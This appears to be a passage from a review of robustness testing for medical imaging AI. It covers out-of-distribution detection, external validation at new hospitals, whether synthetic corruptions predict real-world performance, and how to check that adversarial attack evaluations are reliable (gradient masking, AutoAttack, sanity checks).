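A new organ or disease is a much bigger change than a different setting on the same type of scanner. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied scanner settings using CT scans from 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer. Their models predict outcomes over time, such as how long a patient will survive. They split the scans into two groups by pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness or X-ray tube current, trained on the larger group, and tested on 100 scans from each. In the slice thickness split, for example, the familiar scans had 2 mm slices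 and the unfamiliar ones had 2.5 mm slices.

All 16 models, one for each combination of four settings and four outcomes, did worse on the unfamiliar scans. Zhao and colleagues measured this with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. For overall survival, the C-index fell by only 0.001 when slice thickness changed. For survival without distant spread, it fell from 0.891 to 0.593 when exposure time changed. The unfamiliar scans with that larger drop had longer exposures, which normally reduce noise, so a corruption test that only degrades images could miss this kind of failure. The patients were not assigned to settings at random, though, so differences between the groups may account for part of the drop.

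Detectors borrowed from classification could hardly identify the unfamiliar scans. Averaged over the four settings, the energy score had AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.45, depending on the outcome, and the maximum softmax probability had 0.50 to 0.55. In a survival model, the logits represent risk over time, so a high value does not mean confidence. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed HazardDev, which works from the predicted risk h(tᵢ) in each time interval:

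s = Σᵢ [h(tᵢ) − h̄(tᵢ)],

where h̄(tᵢ) is the average risk in the training data. Its AUROCs were 0.56 to 0.59. That is better, but still weak, and with 100 scans per group chance alone can move a single AUROC by about 0.08 in either direction. The formula has a further problem. Because it keeps the sign of each difference, it gives high scores to patients with a high predicted risk, even if their scans are perfectly ordinary.

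A shift that was easy to detect was not necessarily harmful. Across the 16 combinations, the rank correlation between HazardDev's AUROC and the drop in the C-index was only 0.05.

### Keeping a pathology system within its scope

Zhang, Wang and colleagues built an OOD detector into TRUECAM, a complete system for the two-way lung cancer task. They constrained the network so that slides that look different keep different features, and replaced its last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The system also discards ambiguous parts of each slide. They used 218 slides of healthy lung tissue taken from beside tumours as the unfamiliar images. The test is fairly hard because these slides came from the same public project as the cancer slides and share many of their features.

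The AUROC was 0.960 with Inception-v3, a convolutional network, and 0.983 with UNI and 0.993 with CONCH, two large pretrained pathology models. Inception-v3 did better with a score based on class probabilities, while UNI and CONCH did better with the Gaussian process's uncertainty. With the probability score, CONCH's AUROC was only 0.854. Zhang, Wang and colleagues appear to have chosen the score for each model by its results on these same 218 slides, so the reported AUROCs may be somewhat too high.

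TRUECAM gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one. On familiar slides, conformal prediction makes the set large enough to include the right diagnosis for about 95% of patients. Without an OOD detector, that share fell to 47.7% when the test included as many healthy slides as cancer slides, almost exactly as expected, because half the slides had no right answer available. With Inception-v3 and a detector threshold that caught 98% of the healthy slides, the share rose to 93.1%. The same threshold wrongly rejected 13.1% of the cancer slides, which pathologists would then have to read without the system's help.

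Zhang, Wang and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen in testing may not work as well in use, where other unfamiliar slides could appear. They therefore added a step that enlarges the sets of diagnoses to allow for unfamiliar slides the detector misses. With both safeguards, the share stayed close to 95% for all the mixtures of healthy and cancer slides they tried, but more cases were left undecided.

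### Are far-OOD tests too easy?

Many published OOD tests are so easy that they hardly need AI. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical software company VUNO, compared two ways of separating standard photographs of the retina from other images, including chest X-rays, brain scans and skin photographs. One was a ResNet-18 network, and the other was a set of decision trees that used 39 simple measurements, such as how round the picture is and whether its corners are dark. Both had an AUROC of 1.000, but both had trained on labelled examples of unwanted images. Two of the four collections in the external test set, skin lesions and bowel endoscopy, are also listed as training data.

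The decision trees and the network are both fast enough for a clinic. The study concludes that the trees are faster, taking 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor compared with 183 for the network. However, loading the model and the image took 173 of those 183 milliseconds. In a system that keeps its models in memory, the network would need about 10 milliseconds and the trees about 16, plus the time to load the image.

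But misrouted images do reach diagnostic software, and an easy test can still expose a dangerous fault. The VUNO study mentions photographs of the outside of the eye and even chest X-rays entering the workflow for retinal images, though it doesn't count how often this happens. Without a detector, CheXNet rejected none of the images of hands and arms that Wollek and colleagues gave it, so a developer can't assume that a model will pass even the easiest test. A simple filter would easily fix that fault. However, a filter that checks for a round picture with dark corners would accept a retinal photograph showing a disease absent from the diagnostic model's training data, so near-OOD images need a separate test.

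## The case for testing on real images from other hospitals

A developer can run every noise, attack and OOD test described so far and still not know how well the model will work at the hospital that plans to buy it. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, argue that nobody can learn this by studying the model alone, because performance is a property of "the interaction between the algorithm and the institution". A chest X-ray depends on the detector, the processing software, the technologists' habits and the patients, and all of these differ between hospitals.

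Awais and Rehman want every AI tool to have a profile giving its sensitivity, specificity and false alarms for each scanner, protocol and patient group. They compare this profile to an antibiogram, a table showing which antibiotics work against the local bacteria. Hospitals keep antibiograms because bacteria resist different drugs in different places.

No single image shows how common a disease is at a hospital, but that rate affects what share of a model's alarms are correct, just as the rate of out-of-distribution images does for an OOD detector. With a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, half of the alarms are correct in an emergency department where 10% of patients have the disease, but only about 8% are in a screening clinic where 1% have it. A corruption test would not reveal this difference, although anyone who knew the local disease rate could calculate it.

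Awais and Rehman propose that a hospital test each tool on representative local images before using it, adjust the threshold if necessary, and keep monitoring it after events such as a scanner upgrade. A team of radiologists, physicists and others would oversee the process. A department without data scientists could start with a small local test set and a record of how often radiologists overrule the software. Retraining the model, however, almost always requires the vendor's involvement and a regulatory review. Awais and Rehman don't discuss synthetic tests, but if they are right, a hospital can treat a score on simulated blur as a warning but still needs results from its own images.

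### How much models lose at a new site

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), a systematic review of 83 studies published between January 2015 and April 2021, found that 81% of the 86 algorithms studied did worse on outside data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUROC. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) cite these results in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*. According to AuntMinnie's news report on the review, *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, 41 of the algorithms dealt with the chest, 14 with the brain and 10 with bone, and only three studies collected any of their data prospectively.

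The 81% includes every decline, however small. Of the 70 algorithms that did worse, 28 lost less than 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, 21 lost at least 0.05 but less than 0.10, and 21 lost 0.10 or more. If performance on internal and external data differed only by chance, about half of the algorithms would have declined. The review is still good evidence that losses are common, since large losses far outnumbered large gains, but it doesn't show that four models in five fail at a new hospital. Yu and colleagues couldn't pool the results because the studies differed too much, and they found no study characteristic associated with the size of the loss. Developers may also leave poor external results unpublished, which would mean the true losses are larger than the review found.

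Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, compared internal and external results in 77 studies and found that external results were 6% lower on average. Individual changes ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

There is less evidence from recent years. Suleman and colleagues searched for studies published from 2022 to mid-2025 and found only six on CT or MRI that met their criteria. The median fall in AUROC on external data was about 0.03. Their table gives little support for their conclusion that specificity tends to fall more than sensitivity. Four of the six studies reported both measures on internal and external data. Sensitivity fell more in two of them, the two measures fell equally in one, and only one, on neck fractures, had a large fall in specificity, from 94% to 70%. According to Suleman and colleagues, that study had 50 patients with fractures and 50 without, so the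 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points.

*Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* (Kumar, Dougherty and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial triage tool for neck fractures, made by Aidoc and cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The tool found about 90% of fractures in one large study but about 55% in a later evaluation under real-world conditions.

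The choice of score affects how serious a loss of performance appears. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes models that did well on their own dataset but poorly on others. Their AUROC fell much less than their F1-score. The models typically kept their sensitivity but lost specificity, so the fixed thresholds produced more false alarms. A hospital may be able to correct part of this by resetting the threshold on local images, as Awais and Rehman suggest. But the F1-score also falls when a disease is rarer, so some of its drop may reflect the mix of patients rather than a fault in the model.

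### When the cases are harder for everyone

A model can score lower at a new hospital without having become less reliable. *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) tested eight chest X-ray models from a public competition on images from Stanford, the source of the training data, and on 420 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Radiologists also read both sets. The study used the Matthews correlation coefficient as its score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high only if a model does well on both diseased and healthy cases.

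For an enlarged heart, the models' average score fell from 0.643 at Stanford to 0.517 at the NIH. The radiologists' score also fell, from 0.566 to 0.492, so at least part of the models' fall probably came from harder cases or less certain labels rather than a failure to generalise. Averaged over five conditions, the models' score did not fall (0.570 at Stanford and 0.578 at the NIH).

Rajpurkar and colleagues also photographed the Stanford X-rays on a computer screen with a smartphone, which added glare, odd angles and interference patterns. All eight models did significantly worse on the photographs, by an average of 0.036, whereas a change of hospital did not lower their average score. This is a reason not to treat a test of image quality as a substitute for a test at a new hospital, although two test sets are too few to show how the two effects are related.

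*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions and found that performance varied between hospital systems. One explanation is that models learn signs of where an image came from. If one hospital treats sicker patients, a model can use the contrast or labels typical of that hospital's images to predict the diagnosis, which fails at other hospitals.

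Some of the clearest evidence that imaging models pick up differences between hospitals comes from pathology. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that developers use as a base for diagnostic tools. The models' features grouped slides more by medical centre than by biology. When classifiers built on these features named the wrong cancer, it was often because the slide resembled slides of another cancer from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the features of all but one model could be used to predict which medical centre a slide came from with 93 to 99% accuracy.

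Newer work has reduced the problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) raised the robustness index of every model it tested by between 0.048 and 0.366, with the results tending towards 0.9. The index measures how far biology outweighs the medical centre in a model's features. A higher index is encouraging, but it describes how the features are arranged, so a hospital would still need to check the model's diagnoses.

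### Do corruption scores predict the loss?

Ordinary validation can fail to show which model will perform best on new equipment. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared retinal imaging networks that were trained in the same way and performed about equally well on the standard test set. Their AUROCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training. If scores on corrupted images could distinguish such models in advance, buyers would have a cheap substitute for at least part of an outside trial.

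Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions*, compared each pathology model's error on corrupted images with its error on a separate test set. They trained ten convolutional networks three times each, for a total of 30 models per task, and corrupted the validation images in nine ways, including defocus, colour changes, pen marks and air bubbles. For cervical cells, the separate test set came from more than six hospitals that had contributed no training data.

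Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, studied changes in scanner and in patients' recorded sex. They trained pneumonia classifiers on one group of chest X-rays and tested them on the other. They also trained breast density classifiers on mammograms from one scanner and tested them on mammograms from three others. For comparison, they applied five simple changes (gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpening and blur) to the original test images. They then used a generative model to produce counterfactual images, which show roughly how the same patient's image would have looked on another scanner or if the patient had been the other sex.

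The table gives the correlation between results on each kind of test and results on real images. Zhang, Sun and colleagues produced the pathology figures, and Stammel and colleagues produced the others. For the X-rays, the table gives the figure for the best of the five simple corruptions.

| Real images | Clean test | Simple corruptions | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node slides | 0.37 | 0.51 | – |
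| Cervical cells from new hospitals | −0.02 | 0.45 | – |
| Chest X-rays, other scanner | – | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays, other sex | – | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays, both changed | – | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Mammograms, other scanners | – | below 0.69 | 0.69 |

Scores on simple corruptions predicted performance at the new hospitals only weakly, since a correlation of 0.45 accounts for about 20% of the variation between models. If the 30 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.70, but they came from repeated training of the same ten designs, so the real uncertainty is larger. Still, the clean test had no predictive value for the cervical cells, so a developer choosing between those models would have done better to use the corrupted images.

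Zhang, Sun and colleagues correlated errors, while Stammel and colleagues correlated changes in performance, which is closer to what a hospital wants to know. However, the chest X-rays that Stammel and colleagues used all came from one collection, so a change of scanner there is a smaller shift than a move to a new hospital. They also applied each simple image change at only one strength and included neither noise nor artefacts specific to X-rays, so a better corruption benchmark might have predicted more of the change in performance.

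The high correlations for counterfactual images may also be misleading. Performance fell on images from Philips scanners and rose on images from IDC, another manufacturer. A test that predicted only these two directions could have a high correlation without showing which models would do best. Stammel and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of results that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With nine results for each manufacturer, there are 153 pairs, and 81 of them compare a Philips result with an IDC one. Ordering those 81 correctly and the rest at random would give a τ of about 81/153, or 0.53. The counterfactual images had a τ of 0.49, so they predicted which scanner would reduce performance, but apparently not which model's performance would fall most. Their τ was higher when sex changed (0.70) and when both scanner and sex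 changed (0.83), although in the latter case sorting the four kinds of shift correctly would by itself give 0.77.

Producing the counterfactual images also required training the generative model on real images from the target scanners, though without their diagnoses. A hospital with plenty of unlabelled images could use this method, but a developer couldn't use it to anticipate a scanner that nobody has installed yet.

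Several other medical studies tested the same models on synthetic changes and outside images without reporting a correlation. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* (Young, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021), melanoma classifiers matched dermatologists, but simple changes such as rotating an image or adjusting its brightness produced wrong answers for 6.5 to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set. In one set of clinic photographs, these changes made the answers inconsistent for 16 of 101 lesions, while real repeat photographs of the same lesion made them inconsistent for 24 of 79. The groups of lesions weren't identical, but the simulated changes seem to have understated the effect of taking another picture.

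Navarro, Watanabe and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, compared two ways of training a model to outline organs on CT. Their Dice scores on clean images were nearly equal, at 0.900 and 0.910. The second method did better under nearly all the corruptions, and on an outside kidney dataset it scored 0.670, against 0.486 for the first. Here the corruption tests were a better guide to performance on the outside data than the clean scores, but a comparison of two models can't establish a general rule.

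Training on simulated image faults can also improve accuracy at other hospitals. In *Assessing and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models with Corruption Emulation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) simulated 21 faults in the preparation and scanning of pathology slides. A model trained with these faults reached 92.2% accuracy at a new medical centre, compared with 76.9% for generic augmentation and 57.2% for ordinary training. However, randomly varying the two main stains gave 91.6% with the same network, so colour probably accounts for most of the benefit. Adversarial training did not bring a similar improvement. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, a chest X-ray model with conventional adversarial training did worse than a standard model on 22,433 outside images, and an improved version did about as well as the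 standard model.

Results on everyday images are similarly mixed. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that resistance to small attacks correlated only weakly with performance on newly collected datasets. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict robustness to natural shifts much better than others. For driving scenes, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports correlations of about 0.69 to 0.86 between simulated and real corruptions. A new hospital is a harder case than bad weather because it can change the scanner, the patients and the labels at once.

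### What outside images can't show

One argument for synthetic tests is that they can isolate the cause of a failure. When a model does worse at a new hospital, the result alone doesn't show whether the cause was the scanner, the patients, the disease rate or the local radiologists' labels. A corruption test changes one property of the image and keeps the patient and the diagnosis fixed. If sensitivity falls after the tester adds blur, the blur caused the drop, and the developer knows what to fix.

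Real images can sometimes isolate a cause, but this takes special effort. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) provides scans of one artificial body from 13 scanners, so the anatomy stays the same. But a phantom has no real disease and none of the variety of human anatomy.

Labelled outside images are also scarce. If 2% of a hospital's X-rays show a disease, experts must label about 2,500 X-rays to find 50 cases, and a sensitivity of 80% measured on 50 cases still has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Awais and Rehman acknowledge that reliable labels are a bottleneck. Stammel and colleagues add that suitable images may not exist for rare diseases, new scanners or individual clinics. Outside results also arrive late, because a hospital can't collect images from a scanner until it has one, and the developer may have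 finished the model by then.

Fully synthetic scans may help with the shortage of labels. *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs* (Tushar and Rubin, 2026) ranked five vision-language models on 85,021 synthetic slices of lung CT and again on 26,085 real ones. The two rankings correlated at 0.98 both for detecting a nodule and for estimating its size. For naming the lung lobe that contained it, the correlation was 0.80, and the best model on synthetic scans was never the best on real ones.

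These results are less impressive than they look from the 0.98 alone. In three of the four versions of the detection task, a box or outline appeared on the image only when there was a nodule, so a model could succeed by detecting the mark. On plain slices, the best model had a balanced accuracy of only 65%. For size, only two models did much better than a trivial guess. The synthetic nodules also came from the same public datasets as the real test images. Tushar and Rubin checked whether this mattered by removing each dataset's nodules in turn. The model that did best on the synthetic scans was still the best on the real ones in 26 of 28 comparisons for detection and 19 of 28 for size, but in none for the lobe. They found that lobe accuracy depended more on the surrounding scan than on the nodule, which is a bad sign for predicting performance at a new hospital, where the surroundings change.

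### An experiment that could settle it

The missing evidence is a study that tests many models on both corrupted images and real images of the same patients from different hospitals. A prostate study, *External Validation of a Previously Developed Deep Learning-based Prostate Lesion Detection Algorithm*, had half of this design. Its patients had an MRI scan at an outside institution and then another at the researchers' own, so the two sets of images differed much less in anatomy and disease than images of different patients would. But the study tested only one algorithm, and many are needed to measure whether performance on corrupted images correlates with performance on real images from other hospitals.

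A larger experiment could start with about 100 models for one task, all trained at one hospital but with different designs and training methods. The testers would measure each model's scores on clean and corrupted images and publish a predicted loss before seeing any results from other hospitals. They would then run the locked models on paired scans from several other hospitals. If the true correlation were around 0.45, 100 independent models would give a confidence interval of about 0.28 to 0.59, much narrower than the interval for 30 models.

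The testers should calculate the correlation separately at each hospital, so that differences between hospitals aren't mistaken for evidence that corruption scores can rank models. They should also check whether corruption scores improve on predictions made from clean accuracy alone. A second test set of each hospital's usual patients would show how much of the total drop in performance comes from the scanner and how much from the patient population.

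Repeating X-rays or CT scans would expose patients to extra radiation, so it would be better to begin with MRI or pathology. A laboratory can scan the same glass slide on a dozen scanners without involving the patient again. If corruption scores predicted the losses at every hospital with a correlation near 0.9, buyers could use them to reject weak models before a local trial, but they would have little reason to do so if the correlation stayed near 0.3.

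## When the result of an attack test can be trusted

A successful attack is easy to verify by loading the altered image, checking that no pixel has changed by more than the allowed amount, and confirming that the model gets it wrong. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because a better search might have found an error. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

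Accuracy under FGSM or PGD is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. If a model scores 60% under PGD, its true robust accuracy on those images at that perturbation budget is at most 60% and could be zero. A lower bound requires a mathematical guarantee, such as the one from randomised smoothing.

Some clinical tests still rely mainly on one-step FGSM, the weakest search. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), for example, uses it as its main gradient-based test, although its overall security score has other components.

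### Two results that seem to conflict

Ma and colleagues' PGD attack at ε = 1/255 reduced a ResNet-50 chest X-ray classifier to 0% accuracy. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) reports that a ResNet-50 still classified 61.11% of chest X-rays correctly under PGD at ε = 10, which appears to be a much larger budget.

| | Ma and colleagues | Rodriguez and colleagues |
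|---|---|---|
| Task | Pneumothorax or no finding | Pneumonia or normal |
| Pixel scale | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Budget as printed | 1/255 | 10 |
| PGD steps | 20 steps of ε/10 | 20 steps of ε/10 |
| Aim of the attack | Any wrong class | Least likely class |
| Starting weights | Pretrained on ImageNet | Random |
| Training | Ordinary | Adversarial |

Correcting the units makes the conflict between the results worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, a literal budget of 10 would let the attack replace any X-ray with any other image, so Rodriguez and colleagues must mean 10/255, or 10 grey levels. Ma and colleagues' budget was one grey level, or half a level if it refers to the rescaled pixels. The model that survived therefore faced a budget 10 to 20 times as large.

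The number and relative size of the steps were the same, and with two classes the least likely class is the wrong one. The images and starting weights differed, but they can't be the main cause. The 61.11% came from a network with adversarial training. In the same paper, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, random starting weights and the same X-ray collection scored 0.83% at ε = 1. For networks with ordinary training, the two papers therefore report 0.00% and 0.83%, which don't conflict.

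The 61.11% is also less impressive than it looks, because a program that always gave the same answer would score about 50% under any attack. According to the methods section of *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, the attacks used about 150 test images per class. The adversarial training used a budget of 3/255, less than a third of the test budget. A model that holds up so far beyond its training budget should be tested with a second kind of attack, but the paper reports only PGD for these models.

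Rodriguez and colleagues also recommend choosing the smallest model that performs adequately. With ordinary training, a five-layer network called CBR-LargeT scored 88.37% under PGD at ε = 1, compared with ResNet-50's 0.83%. This directly supports Ma and colleagues' suspicion that oversized networks are more fragile. However, CBR-LargeT scored almost the same under FGSM, 88.83%, so PGD's extra steps caused hardly any more errors. Either the network is robust or its gradients gave the attack little useful information. Testing it on images altered using ResNet-50 would have been an easy way to investigate, but Rodriguez and colleagues attacked each network only with its own gradients.

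### Gradient masking

A model masks its gradients when they don't lead an attack to errors that exist. This can happen by accident. Suppose a model with one sigmoid output gives a diseased image a score of 20 before the sigmoid. The probability is then about 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is the probability minus 1, so the slopes for the score and every pixel are zero. FGSM therefore leaves the image unchanged, and the model looks robust.

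Dividing the score by 10 would not change any of the model's answers, but the probability would be 0.88 and the slope −0.12, giving the attack a direction to follow. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found this fault in a published model for everyday photographs. The model's gradient was zero at almost every pixel, and PGD was ineffective until they divided the model's scores by a constant.

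Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which a defence can hide useful gradients, and a way around each:

- A step such as rounding pixels to whole grey levels has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The attacker runs the rounding normally to get the model's answer, but computes the gradient as if the step weren't there.
- A defence that randomly shifts or resizes the image gives a different gradient each time. The attacker averages the gradients over many random draws.
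- A defence that processes the image through many repeated steps can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through those steps.

Of nine defences tested from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks reduced the accuracy of six of these to between 0% and 9%, and of the seventh to 55%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy.

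A proper test of a defence uses an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. Ma and colleagues built detectors that used a classifier's internal features to tell attacked medical images from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, but none of their attacks tried to evade the detectors. They also tested a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how a network's features are spread around an image. Athalye and colleagues had already defeated that method on everyday photographs, reducing accuracy to 5%.

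### AutoAttack

PGD can also fail because the tester chose a poor step size or loss. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove those choices. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best image so far.
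- Auto-PGD with a different loss, described below, aims at particular wrong classes.
- FAB, a white-box attack, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack needs no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes, keeps those that help, and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

The new loss is the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − max z_other) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, max z_other is the highest of the rest, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class comes first and the logits are (3, 1, 0), the loss is −2/3. Logits of (300, 100, 0) give −2/3 as well, so a model can't hide from this loss by being overconfident.

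The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 models, the most effective form of standard PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00% and 48.53%. Croce and Hein then ran the full AutoAttack ensemble on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10 points lower. They describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence, not the strongest possible attack. It is still widely used, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the same four components.

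Testers can't run the published version of AutoAttack unchanged on many medical models. Its DLR loss needs at least three classes, and the targeted form needs at least four, but a pneumonia classifier often has only two. A tester can instead use the difference between the two logits, which doesn't flatten out when the model is confident. AutoAttack needs further changes for models with a separate sigmoid for each disease, because it assumes that each image has one correct class. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, found no single procedure that handles gradient masking across ordinary, randomised, multimodal and agent-based systems.

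### Sanity checks

Some results are impossible for an optimal attack, so they reveal a weak one. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, which translate into these checks:

- More steps must not help the model. In a white-box test, accuracy under PGD should be no higher than under FGSM at the same budget.
- A larger budget must not raise accuracy, because it includes every change that the smaller one allowed.
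- A white-box attack must do at least as well as a black-box one, since an attacker who has the weights can still use any black-box method.
- With an unlimited budget, accuracy must reach zero, because the attack could turn the image into one from another class.
- Random changes must not find errors on images where the gradient attack found none.

The fourth check doesn't apply to a model that gives the same answer to every image, because its accuracy can't fall to zero however strong the attack. Testers can also use a milder version of the check with ε = 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, which lets an attack turn every image into the same flat grey. The model must then give them all the same answer, so an optimal attack leaves at most 50% accuracy in a balanced two-class test.

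Some real evaluations fail these checks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested models that read marks on voting papers. One of them, a ResNet-20, kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack that could change any pixel to any value, which the paper attributes to gradient masking with the cross-entropy loss. Two of the medical results described earlier also fail. Fime and colleagues' model did better under PGD than under FGSM, and Neethunath and colleagues' ResNet50 did better under attack than on clean images.

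Passing every check is weaker evidence than failing one. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a complete test, although some defences that add random noise can mask gradients without showing those signs.

### Chest X-ray models with 18 outputs

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 papers from 2018 to 2021. Each used only one X-ray collection. Nine tested only two-class models, and nine tested a single architecture. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks such as PGD, but with few steps and small budgets. Only two considered strong defences.

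They argue that two-class tests overstate robustness because models with many labels are easier to attack. Ma and colleagues' results are consistent with this. At a perturbation budget of 0.3/255, accuracy under FGSM was 16.3% with two classes, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four, though accuracy on clean images also fell, from 94% to 84%.

Ghamizi and colleagues' own experiment covered 18 diseases, three X-ray collections and seven models. Since a patient can have several diseases at once, they replaced ordinary accuracy with a top-k score:

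top-k accuracy = (number of labels in both the true top k and the predicted top k) / k.

If the three highest-ranked true labels are effusion, atelectasis and infiltration, and the model's top three include two of them, the top-3 score is 2/3. The reported score is the average over 5,120 images per collection.

As the budget grew from 0.5/255 to 4/255, top-3 accuracy fell from 34.56% to 13%, as expected, but top-1 accuracy rose from 3.84% to 8.06%. An optimal attack can't produce that rise. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space. Another possibility is that the attack raised a loss computed over all the labels, while the top-1 score depends only on which label ranks first.

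The experiment also fails the white-box check. The model trained on all the collections kept 4.78% top-1 accuracy when the attack used the model's own gradients, but only 2.25 to 2.53% when the attack came from other models. That gap is too large to be chance with 5,120 images.

The figures are hard to interpret because Ghamizi and colleagues don't report top-k accuracy on clean images, only that every model had an average AUROC above 0.79. Ranking the 18 labels at random would give a top-1 accuracy of about 5.6%, which lies between the 3.84% and the 8.06%. Healthy patients also have no true top label, because all 18 of their true labels are zero, so the formula assigns one arbitrarily.

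The black-box results suggest that the clean scores may have been low. The model trained on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection scored between 15.66% and 15.81%, whichever of five other models was used to generate the attack. Such similar scores would be expected if those attacks changed almost nothing and the clean score was itself about 16%. The same model's 13.78% under white-box attack would then be a small drop from an already low clean score.

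The pixel scale is also uncertain. The models came from TorchXRayVision, which uses pixel values from −1024 to 1024, and the description of the attacks doesn't give the scale of ε. If ε was applied directly to those values, a budget of 1/255 would be about a two-thousandth of a grey level.

These results can't support Ghamizi and colleagues' conclusion that earlier reports of 100% attack success are "far from true". Their second attack is also evidence against it. It targeted diseases that rarely occur with the model's original top prediction, and it cut the NIH model's top-1 accuracy from 13.78% to 2.69%. If both attacks used the same budget, the first missed most of the errors it could have caused.

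They scored this second attack with a risk measure that multiplies each disease's predicted probability by how rarely that disease occurs with the original one, then adds up the results. Predicting atelectasis in a patient with infiltration adds little, because the two often occur together, while predicting pneumothorax adds more. Unlike accuracy, this measure counts some wrong answers as worse than others. But rarity is a rough guide to harm, because two diseases that seldom occur together might still need similar treatment. Top-k accuracy, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same even when an attack pushes findings below a clinic's threshold.

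### How black-box results depend on the substitute

Most black-box attacks rely on a substitute network. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) measured how much the success of these attacks depends on the substitute's similarity to the target network. They note that earlier medical studies had trained both networks on the same images, which a real attacker often couldn't do.

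They attacked models for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and lymph node slides, with a budget of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.6 grey levels. The table gives the target's AUROC, averaged over FGSM and PGD and over two architectures. "Random" means training began from random weights rather than ImageNet-pretrained weights.

| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph nodes |
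|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random target, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Pretrained target, random substitute | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Both random, different training images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Both random, different images and architecture | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

On retinal photographs, the same type of pretrained target had an AUROC of 0.00 when the substitute was also pretrained and 0.80 when it wasn't. Bortsova and colleagues think pretrained networks retain similar features from ImageNet, so the same changes fool both. Pretraining had the opposite effect on the lymph-node slides, where it also hadn't improved performance on clean images.

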